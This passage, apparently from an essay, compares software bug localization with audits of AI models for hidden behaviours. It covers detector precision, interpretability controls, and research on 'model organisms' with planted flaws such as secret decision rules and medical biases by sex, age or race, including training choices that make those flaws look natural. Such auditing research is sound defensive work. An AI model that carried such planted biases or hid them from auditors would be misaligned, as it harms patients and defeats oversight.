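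| Sheshadri and colleagues, best black-box tool | A guess describes the hidden behaviour | 10 guesses | 35.5% (chat) | 58.0% | No |
| The same, five white-box tools on the group where they helped | The same | 10 guesses | 40.2% (chat) | 46.9% | No |
| Gandelsman and colleagues, neuron analysis | The model misclassifies a generated picture | 100 pictures | 2.1% (similar words) | 9.7% | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues, coverage-guided fuzzing | A generated sentence causes a failure | 10,000 sentences | 15.9% (random changes) | 20.5% | Yes |
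| Cencerrado and colleagues, failure probe on trivia | A failure ranks above a success | Ranks every question | 0.81 (question text) | 0.78 | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 with a sparse autoencoder | A true claim ranks above a false one | Judges every claim | 0.814 (conversation only) | 0.812 | Yes |

The figures for generated pictures and sentences are precisions, because every input that doesn't cause a failure counts against the method. The last two scores are AUROCs, which fall when sound cases get high risk scores but don't reflect how rare failures are.

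### Ten guesses

The combined software technique scores 57% and the best auditing tool 58%. The software technique lists ten suspect statements per bug, the auditing agent makes ten guesses per audit, and a case counts as a success if at least one answer is right. Over 100 cases, each gives 1,000 answers, of which as few as 57 or 58 may be right. Precision could therefore be below 6% for both, although it is higher if some lists contain several right answers.

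Their baselines are very different, however. Ten lines picked at random from an average program in Zou and colleagues' study would include a given faulty line about once in 14,000 attempts. An agent that only chats with the model finds the hidden behaviour in more than a third of runs, so the auditing tool accounts for only part of the 58%. Grading is also looser in the audits, where a language model judges whether a guess describes the hidden behaviour and may accept a vague one. For software faults, a script can compare the list of statements with the programmer's fix.

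Even in software, the hit rate depends on what counts as a hit, because about three quarters of real bug fixes change more than one statement. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) developed a technique that put at least one faulty statement in the top ten for 45% of 395 real bugs, but put every faulty statement there for only 26%.

Pearson and colleagues also cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners said a localization tool is useful only if the fault is among its top ten guesses. Ten is a reasonable limit for programmers, who know from a failing test that there is a bug, but auditors often don't know whether there is anything to find. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a hidden behaviour, and an agent with a 58% success rate lists ten guesses for every model. It would find the behaviour in about three of the five, and roughly 997 of its 1,000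 guesses would be wrong.

### When failures are rare

Detectors that flag individual inputs have the same problem. Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of the inputs the model handles correctly, which is much better than most of the failure probes described earlier. If the model fails on one input in 1,000, 100,000 inputs contain 100 failures and 99,900 correct cases. The detector flags 95 of the failures and 999 of the correct cases, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags are right, a precision of about 9%.

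In general, if failures make up a share f of all inputs,

precision = (hit rate × f) / (hit rate × f + false alarm rate × (1 − f))

The next table applies this formula to the same detector at three failure rates. The last column gives the false alarm rate the detector would need for nine out of ten flags to be right.

| Failures in 100,000 inputs | Hits | False alarms | Precision | False alarm rate needed for 90% precision |
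|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% | 0.011% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.0011% |

A precision of 9% can still be very useful. Someone who read 1,094 outputs at random would expect to find about one failure, but would find 95 by reading the same number of flagged outputs. This precision works well if a person or another model can grade each output in a few seconds, but poorly if every flag blocks a user or delays a release.

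Real probes often do much worse. The probe in the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.80, caught about 32% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate. On the same 100,000 inputs with 100 failures, it would produce about 32 hits and 4,995 false alarms, a precision of about 0.6%.

A second detector can raise precision if its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. With a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, applying it to the 1,094 flags would leave about 90 hits and 10 false alarms, a precision of 90%. But two probes trained on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes. The techniques that combined well on Java bugs drew on different evidence.

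### Warnings that programmers act on

Software teams have long used tools that raise false alarms. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and warns of likely bugs, so it can find a fault before anyone sees a failure. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a static analysis tool that looks for suspicious patterns in Java programs.

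In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night and listing the warnings on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments during code review, when another engineer checks a change before it enters the codebase. Google stopped posting them in 2011, partly because false alarms had made engineers lose confidence in the tool.

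Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the programmer takes no useful action after seeing it, even if the bug is real. It allows none from checks that can stop a program from compiling, and up to 10% from checks that appear during code review. Engineers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and the team that runs the system disables a check when too many of them do. In a later book chapter, Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%.

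These percentages are shares of warnings, not of sound code, so a limit of 10% means a precision of at least 90%. By this measure, the detector with 95 hits and 999 false alarms has a false positive rate of 91%. To meet Google's limit, it could wrongly flag only about one sound input in 9,500, instead of its current one in 100.

Some effective false positives come from poor explanations. One check warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone reported that the warning was wrong. The warning was right every time, but the programmers hadn't realised that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. After the team added this fact to the message, the reports stopped. The auditing agents had a similar problem with the feature for competitive programming. It was a real clue, but they did not know how to use it.

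The share of warnings that are real also depends on when a check runs. Google surveyed engineers about the same kinds of problem at two stages. The engineers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. By the later stage, tests and reviewers had caught many of the serious bugs. AI developers should expect the same effect if they use internal analysis after ordinary testing. If that testing removes nine tenths of the failures, the precision of the detector in the table falls from 9% to 0.9%, even though the detector is no worse.

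Google's limits may not suit everyone. Google can fix most of its services quickly and cheaply after release, so it can often tolerate a missed bug. Makers of aircraft and medical devices may use additional tools. An AI developer worried about a catastrophic failure should accept more false alarms than Google does, if it has enough people to investigate them.

#### The 2013 trial of bug prediction

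Google also tried telling programmers which files were likely to contain bugs. *What's the problem?* (2011), a repost of the company's announcement, explains that Google's tool, like Bugspots, ranked files by how many past changes had fixed a bug in them. Google chose this method because it was fast, easy to explain and, in earlier research, almost as accurate as methods that needed much more computation.

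Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, deployed the tool across the company and found "no identifiable change in developer behavior". The predictions may not have been the main problem, since Boyter (2015) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the underlying algorithm had done quite well at finding bad code when developers reviewed its results. But a warning that a file has had many bugs doesn't tell a programmer what to change. In a review of the study, Peters (2013) lists qualities developers need from such a tool, including messages they can act on and reasoning they can easily follow.

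The researcher whom Boyter quotes thought automated uses, such as deciding which tests to run first, were more promising. Ordering tests doesn't require an explanation for each prediction, and a wrong prediction does little harm. Failure probes may likewise be most useful for choosing which outputs a grader should check first. Companies still work on predictions for people, though. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues at Meta study whether giving extra attention to risky code changes improves review without slowing developers down.

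### Checking a line and checking a feature

How much a false alarm matters depends on how long it takes to dismiss. A programmer can check a flagged line by reading it, following the values that reach it, changing it and rerunning the failing test. In Xia and colleagues' study, developers with a good list of flagged lines took 11 minutes per bug, including the time they spent on wrong entries.

A flagged input is also easy to check when the right answer is known, because the tester only has to run the model and grade the output. Checking a flagged feature takes more work, because the tester has to go through the steps described earlier, from predicting a failure to running a control set.

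CHIVE gives some idea of what the later steps cost. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs roughly $1 to $2 in model fees, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. If only 9% of flagged features caused a failure, investigating them at $1 to $2 each would cost about $11 to $22 per real cause, which is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

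However, CHIVE starts from a behaviour that someone has already observed. When a feature has no known failure, the tester has to imagine what might go wrong, and the auditing agents often failed at this step.

Features are also harder to rule out than lines of code. A programmer can rule out a line by showing that it does what it should. But even if 50 prompts that activate a feature produce no failures, the next one still might, perhaps because the feature matters only in combination with another.

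### Explanations of untrained networks

Some findings are false alarms because they have nothing to do with what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

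The analysis had tested many small brain regions without correcting for chance results. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. If they test a million features unrelated to a failure and accept any result with at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50,000 will appear related. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the experiment with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its learned weights with random ones. Some of the random network's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe trained on them identified positive reviews better than chance. Other researchers have found plausible SAE features and circuits in random networks.

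Correcting for the number of tests removes the stray correlations but may not remove the probe's success, which has a different cause. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "terrible". The probe is detecting information that was already in the text rather than something the network computed.

#### Comparing a network with random copies

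To check for this, a researcher can apply the same method to several random copies of the network. If the real network gets a score T and there are B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies scores as high as the real network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two do, p is 3/21, or 0.14, and the finding could easily be an artefact.

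Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing at classifying film reviews. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although probes on the later layers seemed to do better. At labelling parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

Some findings do pass the test. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe could partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from the vectors that represent its name, with an R² of about 0.45. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the random copies, so the trained model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

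Besides using a random copy of the network as a control, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to see whether a finding is specific to that block, shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained version. None of these controls requires retraining the model, and several take no more computation than running it once.

For a failure probe, a natural control would be a second probe trained on activations from a random copy of the model, with the real model's right and wrong answers as labels. If both probes predicted failures equally well, the tester could still use the predictions but would have no evidence that the model's learned internals had contributed to them. The text-based predictor in Cencerrado and colleagues' study is nearly the same control, and it beat the probe on trivia.

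#### Two explanations that both fit

Random copies can't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0, A alone still gives the right output, so A looks like the complete circuit. B looks complete in the same way if the researcher ablates A instead. The two are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help choose between them.

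An intervention can separate the competing explanations. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that only B matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations. Until someone finds those interventions, a report should list every explanation that fits. Otherwise, a developer who repaired only A would be surprised when B produced the same failure.

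These standards apply only to claims. During early exploration, a researcher can use an SAE to look for ideas without controls, provided they test an idea before reporting it as the cause of a failure.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Most of the hit rates for AI models come from planted faults. Software researchers also relied on artificial bugs for years, and Pearson and colleagues checked whether the results held for real ones. They took 310 real bugs from Java projects and created 2,995 artificial bugs by making small changes to the same parts of the corrected programs. They used the same developers' tests for both sets. The table gives average EXAM scores (the share of the program that must be inspected, so lower is better).

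| Technique | Artificial bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.32% | 7.53% |
| DStar | 5.10% | 4.04% |
| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Tarantula | 5.69% | 4.29% |
| MUSE | 7.81% | 20.61% |

Metallaxis was the best technique on artificial bugs but worse than all the coverage-based formulas on real ones. Pearson and colleagues tested ten claims from earlier papers that one technique was better than another. The results on artificial bugs supported seven of these claims, but on real bugs four were reversed and the other six differences were not statistically significant. The differences on artificial bugs remained significant when the researchers averaged those results into 310 data points, so the smaller number of real bugs doesn't explain the discrepancy.

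The way the researchers made the artificial bugs gave mutation-based techniques an advantage. If an artificial bug changes a plus sign to a minus sign, a mutation-based tool, which tries small changes to the code, may change it back and make every failing test pass. Almost no real bug can be undone by a single change of this kind. About 10% of real bugs involve statements that the tool can't alter, so it ranks those statements last.

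The formulas based on coverage did slightly better on real bugs than on artificial ones, so artificial bugs do not always make a method look better than it is. But results on artificial bugs were a poor guide to which method a programmer should use. Pearson and colleagues cite a similar warning from static analysis, where five tools had an average accuracy of 46% on artificial bugs and 20% on real ones.

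#### How the planting method affects an audit

Planted behaviours in AI models may also favour particular tools. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines whether the training that plants a flaw also damages the model in other ways, and whether that damage affects what auditors find.

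Wang and colleagues first retrained 80 small models in which other researchers had planted a secret rule for deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The original training taught the models to imitate correct answers, while the retraining used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Conversation quality in the original models was 86% of the unmodified model's, and a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked was only 47%. Retraining significantly improved both.

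In one example, an original model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. The simple black-box question failed for a reason unrelated to how well the rule was hidden. A study that used this model could easily overstate the value of internal tools.

The damage can also hide evidence from internal tools. The more a model's general abilities had recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its secret rule. In a second set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

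Training on invented documents left recognisable traces of their subject in some models' activations. This may partly explain why white-box tools in AuditBench helped only on models trained on documents.

#### Biased medical models

Wang and colleagues then built more realistic examples by training versions of Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's sex, age or race bias their answers to medical questions. One group of models was too quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models, starting from ten biased answers, and another model scored the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

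The agent was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. A version of the logit lens, an SAE and steering towards honesty all helped it identify the racial bias, but steering lowered its average score on the age bias by 0.21.

Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Two models could give equally biased answers, but the one that wrote down its reason was much easier to audit. An audit's success rate therefore depends partly on how visible the chosen flaw is, so a benchmark with different flaws might rank the tools differently.

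Bias was not consistently easier or harder to detect in models that better preserved their other abilities. The version of the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models with better conversation quality. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not show that damage to the models' other abilities changed the results.

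They recommend DPO over imitation, and suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers was about the same with q at 0.8 as at 1, but the bias became too weak at 0.6 and below. Lower values of q brought the model's other abilities closer to normal. Researchers sometimes mix ordinary conversations into the training data to make a planted flaw stand out less in the activations. Wang and colleagues advise against this without a specific reason, because it gave the models' reasoning a recognisable style, with more bullet points, for example.

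These methods make the rest of the model more natural, but researchers still chose the flaw and trained it in directly. Even if the model's conversation and activations are normal, it could store a planted bias differently from a bias it had picked up gradually from millions of documents.

CHIVE tested natural failures but set a different task from the audits, so its results can't show how much the type of failure mattered. To find out, researchers could copy Pearson and colleagues' design. They would collect natural failures with known causes, plant a similar failure for each in the same kind of model, and give both to the same auditors with the same tools. The Russian replies would be a good first case, because Anthropic found the training examples that caused them.
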